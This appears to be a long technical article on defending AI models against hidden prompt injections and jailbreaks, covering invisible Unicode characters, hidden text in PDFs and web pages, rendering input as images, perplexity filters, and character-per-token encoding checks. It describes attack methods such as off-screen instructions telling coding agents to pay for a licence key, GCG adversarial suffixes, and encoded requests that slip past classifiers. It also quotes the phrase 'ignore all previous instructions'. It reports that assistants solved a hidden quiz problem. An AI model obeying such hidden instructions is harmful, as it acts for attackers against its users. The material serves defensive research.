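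At the same meeting, the committee adopted a narrower version of the proposal for Unicode 18.0. This version included formal definitions for variation sequences and new guidance on the abuse of invisible characters, especially variation selectors, but not the general definition of a misplaced character. Broader drafts had failed to win agreement because of problematic edge cases, and one commenter objected that the proposal restricted shorthand symbols too much. Mark Davis, who co-wrote the proposal, wanted stronger wording and further recommendations on tag characters. Peter Constable, who chairs the committee, agreed that the wider security problem was important but considered it more complicated.

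Freytag and colleagues originally wrote the proposal to address metadata rather than attacks. Other organisations wanted to use variation selectors to attach invisible metadata to plain text, and Freytag and colleagues wanted to make clear that this isn't an acceptable use. The Unicode Consortium also discussed embedded metadata at an earlier meeting, where the committee recommended closer contact with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops ways to record where digital content came from. If such metadata becomes common despite the standard, filters will find long runs of selectors in harmless documents, and a run's length will be weaker evidence of the sender's intentions.

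Direction marks also differ in how far their effect reaches. For the display name in an email address, the Unicode Consortium permits three marks that act like a single invisible letter and forbids those that can reorder text beyond the name. The same distinction would suit a chat filter. The three permitted marks are enough to keep "C++" in order. The forbidden marks include those in the bank example from *Bad Characters*, where the stored account number differed from the one on screen.

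### Keeping the original

Context rules make mistakes, and a developer can correct them only if the original text still exists. Discarding it also destroys evidence. After cleaning, a loan advertisement that had tag spaces in "funding" and an invoice that contained a hidden order to forward it both look ordinary. An investigator with the originals can decode the hidden order and search older mail for the same instruction.

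AWS doesn't discuss keeping originals. *Unvalidated Trust* proposes logging only the removed characters, which takes less space and exposes less of a user's private message than storing everything. To be useful, the log must record each character's position as well as its code point. Otherwise, a non-joiner removed from the Persian word for "a letter" would produce the same entry as one removed from the middle of an English word, although only the second is suspicious. Using NFKC requires keeping a full copy of the original, or an equally detailed list of replacements, because it also changes visible characters.

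The log should store hidden characters as visible codes, such as "U+E0020". Otherwise an analyst who opens it will see nothing unusual, and an AI assistant that summarises the log could receive the instruction that the filter removed.

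## Comparing the text with its rendered page

None of these filters would change a sentence typed in white on a white page, because its letters are ordinary. A reader sees a blank space, while a program that extracts the document's text gets the sentence. Search Engine Journal describes a court filing with instructions scattered through it in three-point white type, telling AI models to agree with the filing. The fake invoice that Sublime Security found combined this kind of hiding with tag characters.

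### Ordinary letters that nobody sees

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted how often websites hide instructions this way. Their scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found about one injection per 100,000. With pages from two other sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends before the page. Another 4,608 were in the page itself. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, 1,583 of these injections were gone and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. 92% of the remaining 2,939 were hidden.

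| How the page hid the text | Injections |
|---|---|
| Text colour close to the background colour | 2,397 |
| Another element on top of the text | 1,860 |
| Text outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Type no more than one pixel high | 1,358 |
| A container no more than one pixel wide or high | 851 |
| A setting that stops the browser displaying the text | 281 |

The figures add up to more than the number of hidden injections because many pages combined several methods. Some of this text may have been readable, since the first row includes any text with a contrast below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, and many people can read slightly fainter text. Readers may also have been able to see some of the text outside the window by scrolling.

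*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two criminal campaigns that put instructions off-screen or in page metadata. One told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. The security company Zscaler tested the page on an agent run with each of 26 models, and four made the payment.

### A quiz with a sixth problem

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested a much milder hidden request. He gave two AI assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same on the page, but its stored text also contained:

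- a sixth problem, to solve *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0
- a question asking an AI solver to name its maker and version
- a request involving a cryptographic signature
- an instruction borrowed from the film *The Shining*
- two of the visible questions in reverse order

Each assistant received each version once, in a fresh session. Neither added a problem to the ordinary quiz, but both solved the sixth problem in the altered one, correctly answering 3 and 8. They ignored the hidden instructions about signatures, *The Shining* and their own identity, and answered the visible questions in the printed order.

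Both assistants also noted that the extra problem was in the PDF's text but not on the printed page. Claude wrote that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, but it still solved the problem. So the assistants rejected hidden text containing orders to an AI but accepted hidden text that looked like part of the quiz. Four answer sheets are too few to show how often this happens, and Howard didn't control how either assistant processed the PDF.

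Earlier models did worse on an easier task. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) added white text to PDFs of simple sums, instructing the model which answer to give. GPT-4o followed an instruction to call "1+2=3" false. When the researchers showed the models screenshots of two of the files, none of the models could detect the white text.

### How the comparison works

Even ordinary text, such as a quadratic equation, is suspicious if it is stored in a file but doesn't appear on the page. To find such text, a program can extract the file's stored text, render the page as an image, and read the image with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of text back into text. Any stored text that OCR doesn't find may be hidden. Microsoft's email filter also reads words from an image of the message, but it does so to recognize words that have been split up.

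Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool that makes this comparison for PDFs and web pages:

1. It divides the stored text into blocks, such as paragraphs.
2. It searches each block for passages similar in meaning to ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review".
3. It draws the smallest part of the page that contains a suspicious block, and reads that picture with OCR.
4. It lists the words that are in the block but not in the OCR result.
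5. It raises an alarm if the missing words overlap the suspicious passage.

The tool needs both the phrase search and the comparison. Murray's paper quotes many hidden prompts as visible text, and a detector that searched only the text would flag all of them. The picture has to cover only a small part of the page because the same words may be visible elsewhere, which would make the hidden copy seem visible too.

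The extracted text also has to include everything the model will read. Murray found that ChatGPT could read PDF text in a switched-off layer or beyond the edge of the page, while a common extraction program missed it. PhantomLint therefore turns on all layers and enlarges the page before it starts.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test files using nine ways to hide a prompt | 26 | Found the prompt in all 26 |
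| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | Found the prompt in all 113 |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | Flagged none |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 | Flagged 3, all by mistake |

These results give a recall of 100% on real documents and a false positive rate of about 0.09%. The recall is probably overstated, because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for well-known phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's list. Both searches could miss a prompt in unfamiliar words. With its default list, PhantomLint would probably miss Howard's sixth problem, because the tool only draws blocks it has already identified as suspicious.

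Comparing every block would catch the equation, but it would take longer and cause many more false alarms from OCR mistakes, though Murray didn't measure how many. Even with the phrase search, PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set.

### Misreadings, captions and menus

OCR errors caused all three false alarms. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet, and the third involved a passage that its authors had deliberately set in very small type. OCR can also detect text almost exactly the colour of the page, which a person would never see, so PhantomLint blurs faint areas before running OCR.

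Web pages have more innocent hidden text than conference papers. Designers add captions for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, and these captions may not appear on screen. Lumar's *Hidden content* reports that John Mueller of Google gave such captions as an example of a valid use. Many pages also have menus and sections that stay closed until someone clicks on them. Google's search spam policies allow these but ban white-on-white or off-screen text meant solely to manipulate rankings. A screenshot of the page as it first loads contains neither the hidden captions nor the closed sections, so simply comparing it with the page's text would flag both.

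PhantomLint's phrase search should prevent most of these alarms, since the text in a closed menu rarely resembles a request for a good review. But the low false positive rate comes entirely from PDFs of academic papers. The tests included only two harmless web pages, both with visible prompts.

PDFs of scanned books often contain an invisible copy of the words so that people can search them. A rule that flagged all invisible text would flag every such book, but comparing the text with the rendered page would not, because the same words appear in the scanned image.

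A comparison tool may sometimes correctly detect a hidden prompt but wrongly treat it as an attack. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the organisers of ICML 2026 put hidden prompts in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken those rules. A comparison could have flagged every paper sent to reviewers, including those whose authors had hidden nothing.

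Comparing the text with the rendered page can't detect an instruction that is visible on the page. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 web pages with injections, with most of the pages copied from real websites. They checked that each injection appeared in a screenshot and in three text versions of the page, so a comparison should flag none of them. The researchers instead trained a small model to judge screenshots by their content. It wrongly flagged 6% of harmless pages, far more than PhantomLint's rate for papers, though the two sets of documents are very different.

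A program can also look for hiding methods in the file itself, without rendering the page. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) trained a detector on the text of PDFs together with signs such as off-page positions and tiny type. The detector found 971 of 973 hidden prompts and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. Prompt Guard, a detector that received only the extracted text, found about a quarter of the prompts. All the files were artificial one-page documents. The new detector also did well on several kinds of attack left out of its training, but when messages were written as acrostics, it scored the altered file above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

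### Giving the model a picture instead

The form in which a model receives a page affects whether it follows hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages containing injections, in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with the page's full code, which still contains signs that the text was hidden. Part of that difference arose because a fifth of the full-code trials ended in an error, mainly when the page was too long for the model.

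*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a defence called Pictionary, which renders untrusted text in black on a white background and sends the model only the image. The system prompt and the user's request remain text. Because an agent usually can't tell which tool results contain untrusted text, Pictionary converts all of them to images.

The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. DirectInject hides an unwanted request in a document that the user supplies, and AgentDojo puts one in the tool results of an agent doing jobs such as banking or booking travel. With seven fixed attack wordings, pictures never raised the attack success rate and usually lowered it. On DirectInject, the rate fell from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64% for Grok 4.3.

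Attacks with fixed wording can make a defence look stronger than it is, so the researchers also used two automated methods that adapted their attacks to the model's responses. Seven experts spent a total of 144 hours doing the same. The team then pooled the attacks and tried them all on AgentDojo's banking tasks, counting a case as a success for the attacker if any of them worked.

| Model | Worst-case success with text | Worst-case success with pictures |
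|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The researchers tested each model on only 42 to 45 cases, so the improvements for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini amount to one case each. The large drop for Haiku also depends on an unusual system prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. Under the default prompt, none of the attacks they report trying had worked, often because Haiku held back from making payments when details were missing.

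The defence lowered success on customer-service tasks by only about one to two percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Haiku from 66% to 57%, while Kimi stayed at 65%. To edit a file, the model has to quote the existing code exactly, so one missing underscore makes the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted code didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Far fewer tasks failed than edits because models could often try again. Pictures also raised the cost of each task by 26% to 55%.

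Copying errors can make the defence look more effective than it is. AgentDojo doesn't count an attack as successful if the model sends money to a mistyped account number, and the models sometimes miscounted long runs of zeros. When Zhang and colleagues counted these attempts as successes in the test with fixed wordings, the attack success rate with pictures rose by at most 6.2 points, so copying errors explain only a small part of the improvement in that test. They don't report the same check for the pooled attacks.

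### Why a picture helps

Zhang and colleagues argue that models can read instructions in pictures but are less likely to follow them than instructions in text, because developers mainly use text to train models to follow instructions. They gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as a picture, such as to write about a cat or about a dog. The models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the picture. Each kind of instruction worked almost every time on its own, so the models could read the pictures.

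Training seems to affect this preference. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions in pictures, attacks in pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The defence could therefore weaken as developers train models to work from screenshots. The experiment doesn't prove that text-based training created the preference, since some models favoured text before they learned to follow instructions.

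Invisible characters lose their effect for a different reason, which the paper doesn't discuss. A tag character normally draws nothing, so an instruction written in tag characters doesn't appear in the picture. This is true however readily the model obeys instructions in pictures. At worst, a font that doesn't support the characters may draw empty boxes, which don't spell the message either. Look-alike letters also become hard to tell apart in the picture, since a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" have nearly the same shape.

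Pictionary draws the extracted text rather than the original page, so it redraws a white sentence in black if the extraction program picks it up. A screenshot of the original page would not show the sentence.

| Untrusted content | Picture of the extracted text | Picture of the original page |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in tag characters | Absent | Absent |
| White text on a white page | Visible in black | Absent |
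| Closed menu on a web page | Visible if extracted | Absent |
| Instruction in plain view | Visible | Visible |

With Pictionary, Howard's sixth problem would probably appear on the quiz like any other, and a model would have no sign that it was missing from the printed page. A picture of the original page would leave out the problem, but also anything in a closed menu that the user wanted the model to read. Neither picture shows that the file contained hidden text, so an application that needs a warning still has to compare the stored text with the page.

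## Perplexity filters and machine-made suffixes

Some attacks use visible text, so a comparison with the rendered page would miss them, but they still stand out because no person would write them. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that generates such jailbreaks automatically. Defenders usually look for them by measuring a text's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts it.

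### Why the suffixes look like gibberish

GCG adds a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a request that a model would refuse. A program repeatedly changes the suffix to make the model more likely to comply. The standard version does not select for spelling, grammar or sense, and most combinations of tokens are nonsense, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation.

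Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested 20-token suffixes made using two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, in a search with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations. The suffixes raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5% to 79% for Vicuna and from 31% to 96% for Guanaco. Falcon, which the search had not used, answered fewer of the requests with a suffix (70%) than without one (78%). Suffixes do sometimes work on other models, and Jain and colleagues note that some made on open models had worked on ChatGPT. All of these models are from 2023, so the rates don't show how current chatbots would respond.

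### Putting a number on surprise

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score a finished text, a program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next, and combines them:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

*N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. The negative logarithm gives less probable tokens higher scores, measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half scores 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. The formula averages these scores and raises *e* to that average.

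Here is a four-token example with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| tea | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| cold | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The scores add up to 9.21 nats, an average of 2.30 per token, so the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If the last word were "sideways", with a probability of 0.00002, that token would score 10.82 nats and the perplexity of the sentence would rise to 100.

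A trivial change to a sentence can sharply raise its perplexity. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 according to GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Reversing the meaning to "This film is bad" raises the score to 237, while adding one letter to make "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045.

Perplexities from different language models are also not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out. Models have learned from different texts, and their tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. A developer who replaces the scoring model therefore has to choose a new threshold.

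### How an average hides a suffix

Suppose, for illustration, that a message of 100 ordinary tokens averages 3 nats per token and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix averaging 8.

| Text | Tokens | Average surprise in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 100 | 3 | 20 |
| Suffix alone | 20 | 8 | 2,981 |
| Message and suffix | 120 | 3.83 | 46 |

A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the combined text, even though the suffix alone has a perplexity almost three times that high. If 1,000 ordinary tokens preceded the suffix, the perplexity of the whole text would be 22, almost the same as that of the message alone.

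A windowed filter avoids this by splitting the text into short pieces, scoring each one, and flagging the text if any score is above the threshold. With ten-token windows, the message in the table would produce ten scores of 20, and the suffix would produce two scores of 2,981. A window with five tokens from the message and five from the suffix would score only 245, but the next window would lie entirely inside the suffix and set off the filter.

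Checking a message in more windows raises the risk of a false alarm. If each harmless window had a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless message with ten windows would have about a 1% chance of being flagged, and a harmless report with 1,000 windows would have about a 63% chance. Window size is also hard to choose, because a long window can dilute the high perplexity of a short suffix, while a window of one or two tokens can flag an unusual surname. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes scoring each token individually and taking its neighbours into account, which removes the need for fixed windows.

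### The first tests

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five open models. They set each threshold at the highest score of any request without a suffix in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the filters flagged none of these requests until a suffix was added. The windowed filter, with windows of ten tokens, caught all the optimised prompts. The plain filter caught all of them on four models and 99% on the fifth. Averaging barely weakened the plain filter in this test because AdvBench requests are about a sentence long, so the suffix made up much of each prompt.

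The researchers then ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions:

| Model | Rejected by the plain filter | Rejected by the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues considered rejecting almost one in ten ordinary requests untenable, so they suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead. In one defence they tested, ChatGPT paraphrases the prompt, which usually removes the suffix. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10%, which is a good reason to paraphrase only flagged prompts.

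They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and makes the search favour low perplexity. When the search gave more weight to low perplexity, the suffixes soon became no more effective than no suffix. At the highest weight before that happened, almost all passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%, and the share that worked as jailbreaks from 32% to 52%.

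The defence worked mainly because the search program was weak, and Jain and colleagues warned that better ones might appear. Later attacks produce suffixes that are fluent and effective, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) explain in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compared GCG prompts with a much wider range of harmless text. Of the 1,407 prompts it generated with GCG and scored with GPT-2, nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. A few scored below 18, but these still ended in the 20 exclamation marks that GCG's search starts from, and they did not work as jailbreaks. Their low scores are another example of perplexity filters missing repetitive text.

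The harmless text came from seven collections with about 175,000 prompts, including trivia questions, programming tasks and conversations with GPT-4. Some of these prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, so a threshold on perplexity alone that caught the attacks would flag them too. But most of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short, while a GCG prompt always contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length in tokens.

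| Method | Score on all attacks | Score without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Flag perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Flag perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The F2 score in the table combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test, and its scores imply only one false positive among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts. But a single program with a single set of options generated all the GCG prompts, so the classifier could learn the typical length of that program's output. The classifier also missed all 23 of the human-written jailbreaks in the test.

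### A filter that developers can install

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library of safety checks for chatbots, includes a perplexity filter. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* page, the filter scores the beginning and end of a message with a larger version of GPT-2 and flags scores above 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that the filter catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

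The first figure doesn't show the filter's recall, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, which guarantees that 49 of them reach it. Measuring recall would require a new set of attacks. The false positive rate is more useful. It is far lower than the 6% to 9% that Jain and colleagues measured, probably in part because the filter skips messages of 20 words or fewer, where a single odd word can dominate the score. But if one message in 100,000 were an attack, the filter would still raise about 40 false alarms for each attack.

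The filter takes about a tenth of a second per message on a graphics processor and two seconds or more on an ordinary processor. If the filter stops responding, the library lets messages through and logs the failure, so NVIDIA advises developers to monitor it.

### Jailbreaks that read like ordinary writing

In August 2026 a larger test confirmed that perplexity filters miss jailbreaks written by people. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub. The prompts use fluent sentences to set up a role-play, an invented character or a hypothetical scenario in which the model is supposed to drop its usual limits. The researchers tried the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and scored the prompts in windows of ten tokens.

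No perplexity score crossed its threshold in any of the 3,000 records, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed. The records cover the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, so there were about 69 successes per 600 attempts. About nine in ten of the successes were on two models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. A cruder rule based on token ratios filtered 803 other records.

The filter worked as designed, but a well-written request for something dangerous can be as predictable as a harmless one. Alon and Kamfonas had already said that their method did not work on human-written jailbreaks. The audit shows how much that limitation matters for a developer who relies on the filter alone. It doesn't measure how well the filter would catch GCG suffixes on the same models.

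The 346 successes required no effort to evade detection. Pratap and colleagues did not tune the prompts against the filter, and the people who wrote and publicly posted them may never have heard of perplexity. Pratap and colleagues also conclude that no other threshold would help without blocking most harmless messages. This is plausible, since they found that the jailbreaks scored no higher than normal text, but they didn't run this filter on harmless messages, so they have no false positive rate to support it.

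Perplexity can still help detect fluent jailbreaks if a filter looks for low scores. A second rule in NeMo Guardrails divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79, so it picks out messages that are long and easy to predict. This suits jailbreaks that set up a story over several paragraphs. According to NVIDIA, the rule catches 31% of jailbreaks in a mixed collection and wrongly flags 7.4% of other prompts. Many of the false positives resemble system prompts, which are also long and carefully worded. A company whose users paste in contracts or reports could expect more false positives.

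In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter as one of several defences. The injections tried to make Gemini send a user's private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. On Gemini 1.5, at a false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught 69% to 75% of injections that ended in random tokens, but did poorly on readable ones.

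The results on Gemini 2.0 were worse. Three automated methods generated injections without accounting for the filter, and the best from each succeeded in 65%, 98% and nearly 100% of tests with the filter running. The 98% rate came from the method that adds random tokens, which a perplexity filter ought to catch most easily. The filter may have stopped many of the other injections, since these figures cover only the best from each method, but an attacker needs only one that works.

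### Who gets flagged by mistake

Among harmless prompts, Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for short phrases, non-English words, mathematics, program code, misspelled English and unusual symbols. A list of names, part numbers or ingredients should also score high, because each item is hard to predict from the ones before it. GPT-2 couldn't score single-token replies such as "yes" and "thanks", because they have no earlier token to predict them from. A filter needs a separate rule for these replies, and the sensible one is to let them through.

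A perplexity filter's accuracy on languages other than English depends heavily on the scoring model. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages, and NVIDIA warns that both of its rules produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) provides related evidence from the detection of AI-written text. Replacing GPT-Neo, a model trained on more varied text, with GPT-2 made the detector less accurate on multilingual text and raised its overall false positive rate by about six percentage points. People who write in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data can do little to avoid false positives except write to the chatbot in English.

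Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested perplexity filters on harmless messages that were as surprising as attacks. For each of six open models, they gathered 1,012 prompts with machine-made suffixes, most of them fluent, and chose 1,012 harmless questions with similar perplexities. Half of the questions came from a multilingual collection. They measured accuracy with F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. Plain perplexity scored 0.67 on all six models, the same as flagging every prompt. The best windowed filter scored between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the model. Plain perplexity was bound to fail on questions chosen this way, but the windowed result shows that short stretches of surprising text still reveal many attacks.

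In a separate test on Llama 2, they made the harmless text progressively more surprising, as it might be on a service for programmers or for speakers of many languages. They adjusted the thresholds each time to get the best F1 score.

| Perplexity of harmless text compared with fluent attacks | Windowed filter: false positives | Windowed filter: recall | Running total: false positives | Running total: recall |
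|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 37% | 82% | 29% | 84% |
| Twice as high | 49% | 80% | 20% | 83% |
| Three times as high | 99% | 100% | 18% | 84% |

In the last row, the windowed filter got its best result by flagging almost everything. The test also left out some of the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged. The researchers excluded questions in Swahili and Finnish because the tokenizer handled them so badly that their scores were extreme. Nobody seems to have published separate false positive rates for code, lists and poor spelling, so developers have to measure them on the messages their own service receives.

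The "running total" in the table is Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before each token arrives, whereas perplexity measures how surprising the token turned out to be. The detector takes the typical entropy of the system prompt as its baseline. It then adds up how far each of the user's tokens is above or below that baseline, and returns to zero whenever the total would become negative:

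*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

*W* is the running total, which cannot fall below zero, and *Z* is the difference from the baseline. Differences of 1, −2, 1, 2, 1 and 3 give totals of 1, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7. One odd word raises the total briefly, but a suffix keeps raising it until it crosses the threshold. Technical or foreign text may be surprising throughout without causing the same sustained rise in uncertainty.

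Adding up the evidence seems to matter more than using entropy. On Llama 2, a running total of ordinary perplexity scores had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the detector. The detector is also less reliable on attacks that weren't used to set its threshold. When the researchers left out one family of attacks and then tested the detector on that family, it no longer did better than the windowed filter.

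A false positive rate of 18% is too high for blocking messages. If about one message in 24 were an attack, as in another of Alshaalan and Rodrigues's tests, only about one flagged message in six would be an attack at the rates in the last row. They instead used the detector to decide which messages to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier. This reduced calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard by 42%. Recall fell from 85% to 82%, and precision rose from 77% to 81%. A mistaken flag then adds half a second of computing, which the user may never notice.

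All of these methods need the probability of each token, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. A developer can run a small open model alongside the chatbot to calculate perplexity, or count how many characters each token covers, which takes less compute and needs only a tokenizer.

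## Counting characters per token

A tokenizer can expose encoded text without a language model to calculate perplexity. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) of JFrog, a software security company, tested a filter that divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. The filter looks for requests disguised with a cipher or another encoding so that a safety check can't read them but the model can.

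Encoding a harmful request often gets it past a safety classifier. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, 100 harmful requests in each of 19 encodings. Neither blocked any request in Base64, binary, reversed letters or a three-place letter shift, and the study found little evidence that either reacted to the encoding itself. But an encoded request is dangerous only if the model the classifier protects can decode it. Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Llama Guard 3 is built, recovered nothing from 12 of the 19 encodings.

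### Why encoded text takes more tokens

Encoding replaces common strings, many of which have their own token, with rare ones that the tokenizer splits into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan use a passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech as an example. A Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet turns "dream" into "guhdp" but leaves the length unchanged.

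| Version | Characters | GPT-4o tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 613 | 128 | 4.79 |
| Caesar cipher | 613 | 294 | 2.09 |

The filter flags anything below a threshold (2.92 characters per token for GPT-4o's tokenizer), so it passes the plain speech and flags the ciphered one. It adds almost no computation, because an application has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

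Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, provide independent support for the principle. As they randomly replaced more of an essay's characters, the number of characters per token fell roughly exponentially. They were studying tokenizers, so they didn't measure how well the ratio detects attacks.

### The JFrog test

Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and encoded each one in five ways. They then used the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 to try to tell the encoded prompts from the originals.

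| Encoding | What it does | "tea" becomes | Accuracy across the four tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | Writes the letters backwards | aet | 99.1–99.7% |
| Caesar cipher | Shifts each letter three places | whd | 99.4–99.8% |
| Leetspeak | Swaps some letters for similar digits | 734 | 99.4–99.8% |
| Base64 | Rewrites the bytes with 64 letters, digits and symbols | dGVh | 99.4–99.8% |
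| Binary | Writes each character as eight bits | 01110100 01100101 01100001 | 99.4–99.8% |

The filter doesn't have to be set up for a particular encoding. But each tokenizer needs its own threshold, and these ranged from 2.69 for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o. The researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy, so accuracy on new prompts could be somewhat lower.

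They also compared the ratio with perplexity scores from three small models. Plain and encoded prompts overlapped when measured by perplexity alone, but separated clearly when the ratio was added. They reported this comparison only in charts, without error rates, and no independent group seems to have repeated it or the main test.

All the encoded prompts were copies of the plain ones, so the accuracy figures measure how well the filter recognises encoding, not whether it can tell an attack from a harmless encoded message.

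### Mixed text

Ordinary sentences can hide an encoded request by raising the average number of characters per token, just as they can hide a high-perplexity suffix by lowering the average perplexity. Together, the plain and ciphered versions of the speech have 1,226 characters and 422 tokens, or 2.91 characters per token, which is just below the threshold. Adding a second copy of the plain version raises the ratio to 3.34, and the filter passes the whole text.

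Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest a sliding window, which scores a few tokens at a time, as a windowed perplexity filter does. They show one example, in which a five-token window detects encoded text in the middle of normal text, but give no error rates. They chose a short window because the filter could recognise encoded prompts as short as about three tokens.

Short windows are likely to cause false alarms, since common words and punctuation marks are short too. The reply "Yes, I do." has ten characters and would typically become five tokens, "Yes", ",", " I", " do" and ".". Its ratio of 2.0 is lower than the ciphered speech's ratio. A developer could use a lower threshold for windows, or require several windows in a row to fall below the threshold, but would then miss some short encoded passages.

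### Chinese, Arabic and other languages

A Chinese word is often only one or two characters long, so even a tokenizer that handles Chinese well covers few characters per token. The JFrog filter confused ordinary Chinese and Arabic with encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by also running GPT-2's tokenizer, which has few tokens for either script.

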